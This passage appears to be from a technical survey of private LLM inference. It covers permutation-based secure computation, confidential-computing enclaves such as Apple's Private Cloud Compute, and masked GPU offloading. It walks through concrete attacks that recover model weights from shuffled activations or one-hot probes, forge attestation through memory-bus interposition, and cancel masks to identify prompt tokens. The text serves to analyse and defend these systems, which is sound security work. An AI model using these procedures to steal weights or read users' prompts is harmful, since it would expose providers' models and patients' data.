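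The attack needs activations that are almost equal but not identical. Changing a word in the prompt changes them too much, so the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. Systems such as PUMA remove extra bits after each multiplication, and common methods for this can randomly be off by one in the last remaining bit, an error of about 0.000004 with 18 fractional bits. These errors make the activations slightly different each time, even if the attacker follows the protocol.

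### Copies of Pythia-70m and GPT-2

Li and colleagues presented their results in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They attacked Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights, and the original small GPT-2. In their main experiment, the user can choose the prompts, knows the architecture and sees the shuffled inputs and outputs of every linear layer. Each query uses new permutations.

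In principle, the attacker needs only as many queries as the widest layer has inputs, because each query provides one vector for every layer. But the vectors are so similar that small errors can grow when the attacker solves the equations. Li and colleagues therefore used 16 times as many queries (32,768 for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2) and discarded the least reliable directions in the data. They estimate that either attack would cost less than a dollar at ordinary commercial prices, using a prompt that gets a very short answer, though a service using secure computation would probably charge more.

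In the layers examined, at least 99.4% of the values ended up in the right place with 18-bit precision, and at least 97% did with 14-bit precision. Most of the recovered weights differed from the originals by 0.0001 to 0.01. The table shows perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
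| Recovered, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

Before fine-tuning, the recovered GPT-2 was much worse than the original, so errors that look small for single weights add up. It was still a very good starting point, and fine-tuning took at most six minutes. By contrast, in the tests of STIP described earlier, an attacker who fine-tuned GPT-2's shuffled weights without the keys never got the perplexity below 900.

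### How far the attack reaches PermLLM and larger models

PermLLM hides more than the main experiment assumed, because the parties multiply queries by keys on secret shares. The hospital sees shuffled attention scores, but not the queries, keys or values. It therefore can't solve for Wq and Wk separately, only for their product in each attention head. For GPT-2, that means solving for 768² (about 590,000) unknowns at once. Li and colleagues leave this to future work, so they have not yet copied a complete model under PermLLM's rules. They did recover the combined matrices for the values and the attention output, with errors below 0.004 for Pythia-70m and 0.14 for GPT-2.

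PermLLM's decimal arithmetic also lacks the random last-digit error that the attack exploits. But its rounding errors could probably serve the same purpose, because its masks are new for every query. Rounding a number hidden under noise 100 times as large causes an error of about 0.000006 of the number's typical size.

Nobody knows how well the attack works on models with billions of weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and GPT-2's were already less accurate than Pythia-70m's. A wider layer has more values in a similar range, so the closest match is more likely to be wrong. Wider layers also need more queries. ChatGLM-6B's widest layer has 16,384 inputs, so the same rule would require about 262,000 queries. At 3 seconds each, they would take nine days, which is slow but practical for someone who wants to steal a valuable model.

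The firm's model may be easier to copy if it started from an open-weight model. The hospital knows its own prompts, so it can run them through the public model and get approximate activations in their true order. It could use these approximations to align the shuffled activations from many different prompts. Different prompts vary much more than repetitions of a single prompt, so the equations would be easier to solve. Li and colleagues did not test this method.

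### Users who break the protocol

A dishonest user can learn about the weights more directly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, studied SAFHIRE, a system in which the server computes linear layers on encrypted values and the user decrypts the shuffled results. The user can send any input to a layer. If it sends a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, it gets back the layer's weights for that position in shuffled order, each added to a constant for its output.

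For a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries reveal the sorted values for every input without error. Kim and Lee confirmed this in simulations on image models with up to 86 million weights. They don't recover the full matrix this way, because they can't tell which value belongs to which output. But the sorted values were enough to distinguish 20 separately trained versions of the same network and to trace all 15 fine-tuned models to the version they came from.

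Kim and Lee's attack should work on at least the first feed-forward matrix in PermLLM. The user supplies the result of every nonlinear step, so a dishonest user could send a vector of their choice into that matrix and see the shuffled output before GeLU. PermLLM's security guarantees don't cover a user who does this. Kim and Lee contradict themselves about PermLLM. They first write that their attack applies "without modification" to the model PermLLM targets, then exclude PermLLM because they mistakenly say it shuffles only along the sequence of tokens, when it also shuffles the coordinates.

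### Countermeasures

The firm can't easily detect someone repeating a prompt, since PermLLM hides the prompts from it. The firm could limit the number of queries per user, but an attacker could spread the queries over a longer period.

Adding noise to the activations makes them harder to align, but Li and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection because too much noise ruins the answers. In tests on an image model, Kim and Lee still identified all 20 versions when the noise was 100 times larger than the system's normal limit. Noise 1,000 times larger than the limit prevented this, but the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 59%.

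Li and colleagues also suggest computing LayerNorm on secret shares, so that the user never sees both the input and the output of the same linear layer. They expect this to make weight recovery impossible and add only a slight delay. The delay may be larger than that. In *PermLLM*'s measurements over the faster connection, PUMA's version of LayerNorm took 0.35 seconds and PermLLM's took 0.02. With two of these steps per layer, a layer that now takes 0.12 seconds would take about 0.8 seconds. The protection is also untested. The hospital would still see shuffled values before and after longer stretches of the model, and might recover several layers' weights as one combined matrix.

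## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

An enclave lets the server run the model on the real prompt and weights without being able to read either. The provider releases its weights only to software it has approved, and the user encrypts the prompt so that only that software can decrypt it. STIP uses enclaves for a few small steps, but here the whole model runs inside one. A well-configured system loses less than 10% of its speed. But the user and the provider have to trust the chip manufacturers, the software in the enclave and everyone with physical access to the machines. In 2025, researchers disclosed that someone with physical access could forge an enclave's attestation using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

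### Privado's three roles

*PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) describes much the same situation as the hospital example. A company has trained a model that finds diseases in medical scans and wants to sell the service to hospitals, but it has no cloud of its own. *PRIVADO* calls the three parties the model owner (the provider), the cloud provider (the server) and the model users.

In Privado, the model owner uploads its code to an enclave, checks the attestation, agrees on a key with the enclave and sends the encrypted weights. Each hospital then checks the same enclave and agrees on its own key, so hospitals can't read each other's scans. The model's architecture is public. Privado ran small image models on ordinary processors, but newer systems for language models follow nearly the same steps.

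### How the keys reach the enclave

The firm first encrypts its weights and stores the encrypted file with the cloud company. It keeps the decryption key (the weight key) on a key server that releases it only under fixed rules. The steps below combine the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with a safeguard that Meta's system for WhatsApp uses against reused reports.

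1. The cloud company starts the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key for decrypting it.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the hash and the public key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
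4. The firm's key server checks the certificate, the signature and the hash. If they are correct, it encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
5. The enclave decrypts the weight key and uses it to decrypt the weights.
6. The hospital's computer sends the enclave a random number and asks for a new report that includes it. Nobody can answer with an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
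7. The hospital's computer makes the same checks as the firm's key server, then encrypts the note with the public key from the report.
8. The enclave decrypts the note, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer.

The report has to contain the enclave's public key because the cloud company carries all the messages. Privado uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Suppose the enclave picks the secret number 5 and sends 3, the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 29. The hospital picks 12 and sends 7, the remainder of 2¹². The hospital calculates 3¹² and the enclave calculates 7⁵. Both get a remainder of 16, which becomes their shared key. The cloud company sees only 3 and 7, and with numbers of realistic size it couldn't work out the key. But it could replace the 3 with a number of its own and end up sharing a key with the hospital. The signed report prevents this because it includes the enclave's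 public key, which is 3 in this example.

Prompts also have to stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. In some services, the cloud company decrypts each prompt before forwarding it to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this setup can still protect the weights, but the cloud company can read every prompt.

The weights are only as safe as the key server. If the firm uses the cloud company's own key service, an attacker who takes over the firm's cloud account can change one access rule and decrypt the model. The cloud company could also bypass the rules itself. The firm can avoid both risks by running its own key server, but then it has to secure that server and check attestation reports correctly.

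### What each party sees

| Party | Keys | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weight key | Its own weights and the enclave's reports |
| Server | None | Encrypted weights, prompts and answers, with their sizes and timing |
| User | Key for its own messages | Its own prompt and answer, and the enclave's reports |
| Enclave | All of the above | Everything in readable form |

Properly encrypted data looks random, so a simulator could imitate the messages the server receives, given their sizes and timing. But the server owns the machine that decrypts them. Whether it learns more depends on how well the hardware isolates the enclave, and no theorem guarantees this isolation.

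Pooling what the parties see does much less damage here than in STIP. Together, the firm and the cloud company still can't read the notes, because the firm's key opens only the weights. A hospital can't help the cloud company get the weights either, because the hospital's key opens only its own messages. To learn more, the parties would have to change the software or attack the hardware.

### From small enclaves to graphics processors

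Privado used Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program and has limited memory. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. These confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software and, according to *OTRO* (2026), use several terabytes of memory. But everyone then has to trust the whole operating system inside the virtual machine, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

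Large language models also need graphics processors, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first with its own enclave. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the H100 still needs an enclave on the main processor to handle the readable prompt, split it into tokens and load the weights. The virtual machine checks the graphics processor's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection to it. Without encryption, traffic on this connection could expose the firm's model. *CloakLM* (2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed neural networks exactly from such traffic alone.

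Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide last updated in October 2026, notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its connections to other H100s. Meta relies partly on such fast connections being hard to tap. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the connections between graphics processors.

### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4–8% on the H100, with smaller losses for longer prompts and larger batches. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they also report the poor results that standard settings produce.

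| Test | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Llama2 on an Intel processor, confidential virtual machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| H100 | 4–8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) on four Blackwell B200s | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight B200s | about 3% |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| One B200, adjusted software | under 1% |

The large slowdowns come from communication, not calculation. The main processor sends the graphics processor many small jobs, and protection adds about 12 microseconds to each. In a test program with about 181 jobs per step, each step's time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. These delays explain a little over half of that increase. When Asad and Grunseid bundled all the jobs of a step into one, protection added less than 4% to the step's time. With several graphics processors, encrypting the traffic between them adds further overhead.

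At the speed measured for unprotected LLaMA2-7B in STIP's tests, a 200-token summary takes 2.4 seconds. Running the model in an enclave with an 8% loss of speed would raise this to 2.6 seconds. STIP takes about 6 seconds, partly because it has to wait for the user after every token, which an enclave doesn't have to do.

### Why the hospital must trust the software

The enclave handles the notes in readable form, and the firm often supplies the software that runs there. That software could save every prompt or send it to the firm. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because it proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless.

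NVIDIA acknowledges this problem in its reference design, which has a separate model provider, data owner and platform operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider or against an application that logs prompts. It leaves the parties to agree on logging rules, network connections and approved software, with outside audits where the stakes are high.

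Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all three parties inspect the source code. The firm can still keep its weights secret, because the software in the enclave is a general program that can load many models. But whoever builds the program could add something that wasn't in the source. The hospital can't be sure that a program built by the firm doesn't copy the notes, and the firm can't be sure that one built by the cloud company doesn't copy the weights.

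A reproducible build solves this problem. Anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, so the hospital can build its own copy and compare the hash with the one in the attestation report. Few hospitals could do this themselves, but the others could pay an auditor.

The amount of code makes inspection difficult. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, has 3.6 million lines of code including its dependencies, according to *Here is a GIFT* (2026). A flaw anywhere in that code could expose prompts even if the firm is honest.

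Public logs of approved software also help if the firm passes an audit and then starts a different version that records one hospital's notes. This version has a different hash. If the hospital's computer accepts only hashes in a public log, the firm has to publish the new hash before it can receive any notes. Nobody can remove the entry later without leaving evidence. The log gives researchers a complete list of what to inspect, though it doesn't stop the firm from publishing bad software.

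### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. When it started in 2024, Apple was both the model provider and the model server, so its promise that not even its own staff could read users' requests depended on the hardware and on outsiders inspecting the software.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server uses a request only to produce the answer and then deletes it. The server picks new encryption keys for its storage at every restart and doesn't keep the old ones, so nobody can read data that an error left behind. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, points out that Apple can keep such a promise only if it doesn't train models on the requests. Apple mentions using them only for inference.

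Apple's administrators have no special access. The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and they run only code that Apple has signed. Only log entries and measurements in formats that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. These limits are stricter than those of an ordinary cloud service, where an engineer fixing a fault might copy users' data by accident.

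Apple also publishes every production version of its server software and records the version's hash in a public log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log. But Apple has up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, so a harmful version could run for some time before outsiders could examine it. Apple also writes the device software that performs these checks, so users have to trust that as well.

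Finally, Apple hides who sent each request. A relay run by another company removes the device's internet address. The device authenticates with a single-use token, which Apple signs without seeing, so Apple can't trace the token back to a person. The device then encrypts the request for a small group of servers. If an attacker controlled one of 1,000 servers and each device picked ten at random, the attacker could decrypt about 1% of requests but couldn't choose whose. This works well with millions of users, but it would help the hospital less if the firm had only a handful of customers.

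In 2026, Apple began running some of its models on Google's cloud, so the model server for those requests is now a separate company from Apple. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these machines use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It also keeps a ledger of the machines, which can't be altered without detection. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent manufacturers.

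### Google, Meta and designs with a separate provider

Google and Meta each run a similar service, acting as both model provider and model server. Each company's main promise is to keep users' prompts hidden from itself.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service for Gemini models. AMD enclaves receive the requests, but the models run on Google's own chips, which Google says have protection comparable to that of a typical enclave. The user's device checks the first server, which then checks the next. Google's internal systems decide whether each server is genuine. At launch, Google published hashes of its programs and had an outside company audit the design, but outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Users therefore had to trust Google more than Apple's design requires them to trust Apple.

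Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Since May 2026, it has also powered Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta's AI assistant, as Reuters reported in *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Cloudflare, a separate company, keeps the log of approved software. Meta lets researchers examine the programs but not the models or their standing instructions. Meta loads the models in a format that can't contain executable code.

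Meta also filters the enclave's log messages. Only messages that match an approved pattern can leave, and the filter is part of the attested software. Web searches also send data out of the enclave. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Each prompt can lead to five queries of up to 100 characters, enough for a patient's name and diagnosis. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn searching off, as a hospital would probably have to do.

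Neither service solves the firm's problem, because the owner of the weights also runs the machines. NVIDIA's design and the one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate these roles. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is a set of principles, not a description of a running service.

| System | Provider and server | What it aims to protect | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Both Apple, with Google as the server for some models | Prompts | Software and its log |
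| Google | Both Google | Prompts | Hashes and an audit |
| Meta | Both Meta | Prompts | Programs and their log, but not the models |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Separate | Prompts and weights | Source code and finished program |
| NVIDIA | Separate | Weights, and prompts from the server | Whatever the parties agree on |

Similar services are on sale. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one meant to keep prompts from the infrastructure company, the model provider and Cohere itself. The firm could also build its own service on rented machines. Google Cloud offers virtual machines with attestation for both kinds of processor, and open-source software for encrypting prompts.

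### Side channels

An enclave hides the contents of memory better than it hides how a program uses memory. Grover and colleagues found that the Torch software they tested wrote a zero to memory whenever ReLU received a negative number and otherwise wrote nothing. An operator who controls the operating system could observe this difference without decrypting anything.

They recorded these patterns for images they knew and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier then identified encrypted handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and objects in small colour photographs with 71%, compared with 99% and 79% for the models inside the enclaves. Privado prevents the attack by making the program access memory in the same way for every input, and runs 17% slower on average.

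Language models have a similar weakness in the embedding lookup. Unlike PUMA, ordinary software in an enclave reads only the row it needs, so an operator who can see which row was read can identify the token. Splitting text into tokens also requires lookups. *OTRO* tries to hide these lookups with oblivious RAM, which disguises which memory locations a program uses.

Chip manufacturers don't promise to stop every such attack. Meta notes that AMD's protections don't cover some attacks that watch the processor's cache, so software has to guard against them. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several failures that exposed enclaves or their contents. CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to break the integrity of AMD's confidential virtual machines, and HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted data. In 2025, Google found a flaw that let an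 attacker load malicious low-level code into AMD processors.

### Physical attacks on memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the current generation of server enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory chips. They built the device from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which an employee of a cloud company might have.

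The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can see when a value repeats. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the newer method scales to a terabyte.

On a fully updated Intel server, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. With this key, they could sign reports for enclaves that didn't exist. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran an unprotected language-model interface that passed every check. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine.

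Both manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, can't repair the memory encryption of existing chips. The weakness will therefore last as long as these machines stay in use.

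Meta excludes attacks on attestation from its threat model because it believes they would require help from a hardware manufacturer. On Intel's processors, such attacks no longer require that help. But Meta uses AMD processors, where the published attack obtained a program's key but not the processor's attestation key.

Good locks on the cloud company's data centre aren't enough if the firm's key server accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge a report, and the key server would then send the attacker the weight key. The attacker would also need the encrypted weights, which the cloud company already has. To prevent this, the firm and the hospital can accept reports only from processors they know are in a secure building, as some services have begun to do since the attack. Apple's ledger of machines serves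 the same purpose. Requiring hardware from two manufacturers also helps, because one stolen key is then not enough.

### Whose secret is lost

| What fails | The firm's weights | The hospital's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of a running enclave | Exposed | Exposed while the attacker has access |
| Attestation key | Exposed if the attacker also has the encrypted file | Exposed if the attacker can redirect them to a false enclave |
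| Firm's key server | Exposed if the attacker also has the encrypted file | Safe |
| Software that secretly logs prompts | Safe | Exposed to whoever receives the logs |

A single successful attack can expose the model provider's whole model, because every request uses the same weights. Replacing the key that encrypts the weights doesn't help once someone has copied the model. Even the encrypted file is worth stealing, since a thief can keep it and decrypt it if the key later leaks.

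The hospital's loss depends more on timing. If the enclave uses new keys for each conversation and deletes them afterwards, a later break-in doesn't expose earlier notes, even if the cloud company recorded all the traffic. In STIP, by contrast, one leaked key exposes every recorded prompt that used it. Even with new keys for each conversation, a forged enclave can read every new note it receives, and the hospital would see a valid attestation report each time.

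Old software is a risk to both the firm and the hospital. If an approved version turns out to have a flaw, the cloud company could run that version again and exploit the flaw, and the software's attestation would still be genuine. The firm's key server and the hospital's computer therefore have to stop accepting that version. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list expires after a day.

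## Splitting the model between an enclave and an untrusted GPU

An enclave can pass its heaviest calculations to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) without revealing the prompt. It masks the hidden states, the GPU multiplies them by the weights, and the enclave removes the mask from the result. Masking and unmasking must take much less work than the multiplication itself, so designers use shortcuts, which often leave a pattern that the GPU's operator can exploit. Of the four designs described here, only ObfuscaTune tries to hide the weights from the GPU as well. SpliTEE has the soundest mask but runs about eight times slower than an unprotected GPU.

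### Why only part of the work stays in the enclave

Many enclaves run on a computer's main processor, which is slow at large matrix products. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B took 14 times as long inside an Intel confidential virtual machine as on an ordinary GPU. The same processor without protection took 13 times as long as the GPU, so the protection itself added little time.

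Some newer GPUs have their own enclaves, but a cloud company may own only a few of these GPUs. Belikov and Fedotov designed GELO for a data centre with a few protected H200s and many unprotected L40S GPUs.

Most of the computation is multiplication by the weights. For each token in one layer of Llama-2-7B, Belikov and Fedotov count about 67 million multiplications for the four attention matrices and 135 million for the feed-forward block. Comparing a token with the earlier ones takes about 8,000 multiplications per earlier token, so it exceeds the weight multiplications only beyond about 25,000 tokens. Functions such as softmax and LayerNorm stay in the enclave because they need little arithmetic and the enclave generally can't remove a mask from their output. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a similar division in systems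 that protect a provider's weights on a user's device.

### Masking a matrix product

Let H be a matrix of hidden states with one row per token, and W a weight matrix. With a left-hand mask, the enclave draws a secret invertible matrix A and uses the fact that

(AH)W = A(HW).

Suppose H has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), W has rows (1, 3) and (2, 0), and A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

1. The enclave computes AH, which has the rows (5, 5) and (4, 3), and sends it to the GPU.
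2. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns the rows (15, 15) and (10, 12).
3. The enclave multiplies the result by A⁻¹, whose rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). It gets (5, 3) and (5, 9), which are the rows of HW.

The GPU's operator can read all of W. It also learns the number of tokens, but every row it receives mixes both tokens. If A is a rotation, the operator can also calculate HᵀH, because (AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH. HᵀH shows how the coordinates vary together across the tokens.

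A right-hand mask R mixes the coordinates of each token instead of mixing the tokens, using (HR)(R⁻¹W) = HW. This also disguises the weights, but the GPU obtains the true product HW. An additive mask M uses (H + M)W − MW = HW. It can hide H very well but, as in Maverick, the design needs an efficient way to compute MW.

*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) uses right-hand masks in a setting with a model provider, a data owner (the user) and a cloud company (the server). Talaria, the system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses additive masks. Talaria and SpliTEE each involve only two parties, the user and a company that both owns the weights and runs the GPU.

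| System | Who owns the weights | Weights on the GPU | Mask | Case for its privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObfuscaTune | A separate provider | Disguised | Right-hand | Too many unknowns to solve for |
| Talaria | The company that runs the GPU | Readable | Additive | A statistical bound and three attacks |
| GELO | Anyone (open weights) | Readable | Left-hand | Several kinds of attack |
| SpliTEE | The company that runs the GPU | Readable | Additive | Differential privacy and a trained attacker |

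Only ObfuscaTune fits the firm in the example. To use Talaria or SpliTEE, the firm would have to run its own GPUs or show its weights to the cloud company. GELO would suit a hospital that is willing to use an open-weight model.

### ObfuscaTune hides the weights but reveals the keys and values

1. The firm sends its weights to an enclave at the cloud company. The enclave disguises the attention and feed-forward matrices and moves them to an ordinary GPU. It keeps the embedding table, the normalisation and the output layer, about 5% of the weights of GPT2-XL.
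2. The hospital sends its encrypted note to the enclave, which decrypts it, looks up the embeddings x and gives the GPU xR.
3. The GPU computes (xR)(R⁻¹Wq) = xWq = Q, and K and V in the same way. It runs attention on them and multiplies the result by an output matrix that carries a second mask.
4. The enclave removes the second mask and continues with the next step. The feed-forward block works similarly.

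The cloud company therefore sees the true queries, keys and values in every layer. Frikha and colleagues argue that the company still can't find x or Wq, because for any invertible matrix B, the pair xB and B⁻¹Wq gives the same Q. This is correct if it knows nothing else about the prompt or the model.

But if the firm started from an open-weight model, the company can compare R⁻¹W on the GPU with the public W and solve for R, as it can with STIP's permutation. In Frikha and colleagues' experiments, the small matrices that LoRA adds also sit outside the enclave, so the original weights stay separate from the fine-tuning.

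Even when the weights are secret, a cloud company with a user account could submit its own text, record the value vector for each token and recognise the same tokens in other customers' notes, as it could with the enclave version of STIP. This works because a token has the same value vector wherever it appears in the first layer of a model like LLaMA. Frikha and colleagues point out that the enclave lets only the data owner query the model, but this no longer prevents the attack once the firm sells the same model to a second customer. They also suggest drawing new masks every hour or so to prevent frequency analysis, but that wouldn't help here because Q, K and V don't depend on the masks.

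Frikha and colleagues ran no attacks, arguing that authentication rules them out. They showed that the type of mask affects accuracy. Some matrices stretch vectors much more in one direction than in another, which magnifies rounding errors. After fine-tuning with arbitrary random matrices, GPT2-XL answered none of the questions in one test correctly. It scored 32.6% with rotations, which don't stretch vectors, and 32.4% without protection. Fine-tuning took 1.5 to 4.3 times as long as usual with a second GPU in place of the enclave, and would take longer with an enclave on a main processor.

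### Talaria's masks leave some directions uncovered

In Talaria, the hospital's text goes to a confidential virtual machine in the company's data centre. This machine handles the embeddings, normalisation and attention, chooses the next token, and stores the KV cache. The company's ordinary GPUs do the multiplications by the weights.

The virtual machine has to calculate MW without knowing W. It first draws a matrix B with m rows and d columns, where m is less than d, and sends it to the GPU, which returns BW. For each new token, the machine draws a secret matrix P and uses the mask M = PB. It can calculate MW as P(BW).

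Huang and colleagues prove an exact statement about additive masks. If every coordinate of the mask is independent and uniform over a range of width λ, then an attacker choosing between two equally likely inputs e₁ and e₂ is right with a probability of at most

½ + ½ × (total difference between e₁ and e₂) / λ,

up to a maximum of 1. In the toy vocabulary, "chest" is (2, 6, 1) and "pain" is (3, 1, 6), a total difference of 11. With masks between −550 and 550, an attacker could tell the two apart at most 50.5% of the time, however much computing power it had.

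Talaria's masks don't satisfy the theorem's condition, because they are all combinations of the rows of B, and the company has B. Suppose B has the single row (1, 2, 1) and the virtual machine draws 10 as its secret. The mask is (10, 20, 10), so "chest" becomes (12, 26, 11). The company subtracts the third number from the first and gets 1, then subtracts twice the first from the second and gets 2. The mask cancels in both cases, so these are also the results for the original vector. The other three tokens give different results:

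| Token | First − third | Second − 2 × first |
|---|---|---|
| no | −3 | −2 |
| chest | 1 | 2 |
| pain | −3 | −5 |
| fever | −2 | 7 |

A fresh secret for every token doesn't prevent this, and the company doesn't need repeated queries or known prompts. In a real model, d − m such combinations survive for every token, apart from rounding errors. The company owns the embedding table, so it can compare the surviving combinations with every token in the vocabulary.

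Huang and colleagues warn against this weakness in their appendix, where they require masks that cover all directions. But their protocol keeps m below d so that BW doesn't reveal W. If m were equal to d, the masks could cover all directions, but anyone who read BW could solve for the weights. Calculating P(BW) would also take as much work as the multiplication that the protocol is meant to spare the virtual machine.

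The limit on m does little to protect the weights in any case. The virtual machine sees both the input and the output of every weight matrix, so a user who read its memory could solve for W after enough tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore rely on attestation and isolation to stop users from reading their own virtual machines.

Keeping B secret probably wouldn't be enough either. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) attacked systems that hide weights on a user's device and build their masks from a small secret set of vectors. An attacker who collects many masked values can work out which directions the masks cover. The attack recovered the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes.

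In Talaria's own tests, the best of three attacks recovered about 97.6% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.3% with Talaria. As Huang and colleagues describe them, none of the three attacks first removes the directions covered by B. Talaria's answers in the tests were identical to the unprotected model's. With up to 32 users on a machine with eight H800 GPUs, Talaria also responded faster than a system that ran a separate protected copy of the model for each user.

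### GELO mixes the tokens of a batch

GELO uses a new left-hand mask A for every batch, and a batch can contain tokens from several users. The enclave runs the first few layers and the last one entirely. In the other layers, the GPU computes the queries, keys and values, and the enclave does the rest. Belikov and Fedotov recommend making about 5% of the rows random "shield" vectors, up to ten times as long as the real ones. They state that they offer no cryptographic proof.

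The paper's main argument is that the GPU's operator sees only U = AH. For any invertible matrix B, the pair AB⁻¹ and BH gives the same U, so U alone doesn't determine H. But the operator also knows the model and can use it to test guesses about H.

Suppose a batch contains "no" = (1, 0, 4) and "pain" = (3, 1, 6), and A is the same as in the first example. The GPU receives (5, 1, 14) and (4, 1, 10). For both rows, −4 times the first number plus 6 times the second plus the third is zero. The same then holds for every mixture of these rows, including the original vectors. The operator can run this check on the whole vocabulary:

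| Token | −4 × first + 6 × second + third |
|---|---|
| no | 0 |
| chest | 29 |
| pain | 0 |
| fever | 44 |

Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, and Belikov and Fedotov mostly tested their defence on batches of 64 to 1,024 rows, which leave thousands of equations like this one. The operator could guess a prompt's first token, run the public model up to the layer in question and check the resulting hidden state against the equations. It could then do the same for the second token, as in the vocabulary-matching attack on STIP. If the batch contains several prompts, several first tokens pass the check, and the operator can follow each of them. Keeping the early layers in the enclave doesn't help, because the operator can compute those layers for its own guesses. Each shield vector removes one equation, but the real rows still satisfy the rest.

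This attack follows from the algebra, but nobody has published a test of it, and rounding errors would make the check less exact. Padding every batch to at least 4,096 rows would prevent the attack, but it adds a lot of overhead during generation, when each user adds only one row at a time.

Fresh masks stop an operator from finding A by averaging over many batches. Belikov and Fedotov also show that other batches reveal nothing more about a text if the texts in different batches are independent. But if the hospital sends the same note twice, the note's hidden states satisfy the equations of both batches, which narrows the search.

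Belikov and Fedotov tested other kinds of attack:

- **Signal separation.** These methods look for statistically independent sources in a mixture, much as software separates voices in a recording. Without strong shields, the best method's typical result had a similarity of about 0.42 to 0.53 with the true hidden state, where 1 means the same direction. Some results were almost perfect. With the strongest shields, 95% of the results scored below 0.28.
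- **Known tokens.** Telling the attacker 100 of the hidden states in a batch made it much worse at finding the others. Without this help, its best 5% of results had a similarity of at least 0.34 with the true hidden states. With it, that threshold fell to about 0.2.
- **Trained networks.** A network with 60 million weights tried to recover the individual hidden states. It did little better than chance (6.5%) when a batch mixed dozens of short texts. With four texts of 64 tokens each, it gave the right answers a probability of 41%, even with some shielding. In an easier test, a network had to recognise which texts were in a batch. It gave the right ones a probability of 50% with shields ten times as long as the real rows, when chance was 6%.

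In the usual 16-bit formats, the model's top prediction stayed the same at least 98.8% of the time. At the best batch sizes, a single offloaded step took about 20% longer with masking than without it. But with 512 rows, creating and applying the mask took 2.8 milliseconds, while the multiplication took 0.44. GELO's enclave is also a GPU, so on these timings it would have finished sooner by doing the multiplication itself. In a working prototype with CodeLlama-7B, speed fell from 3,679 tokens per second to 669, mostly because of the time spent moving data between processes.

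### SpliTEE and differential privacy

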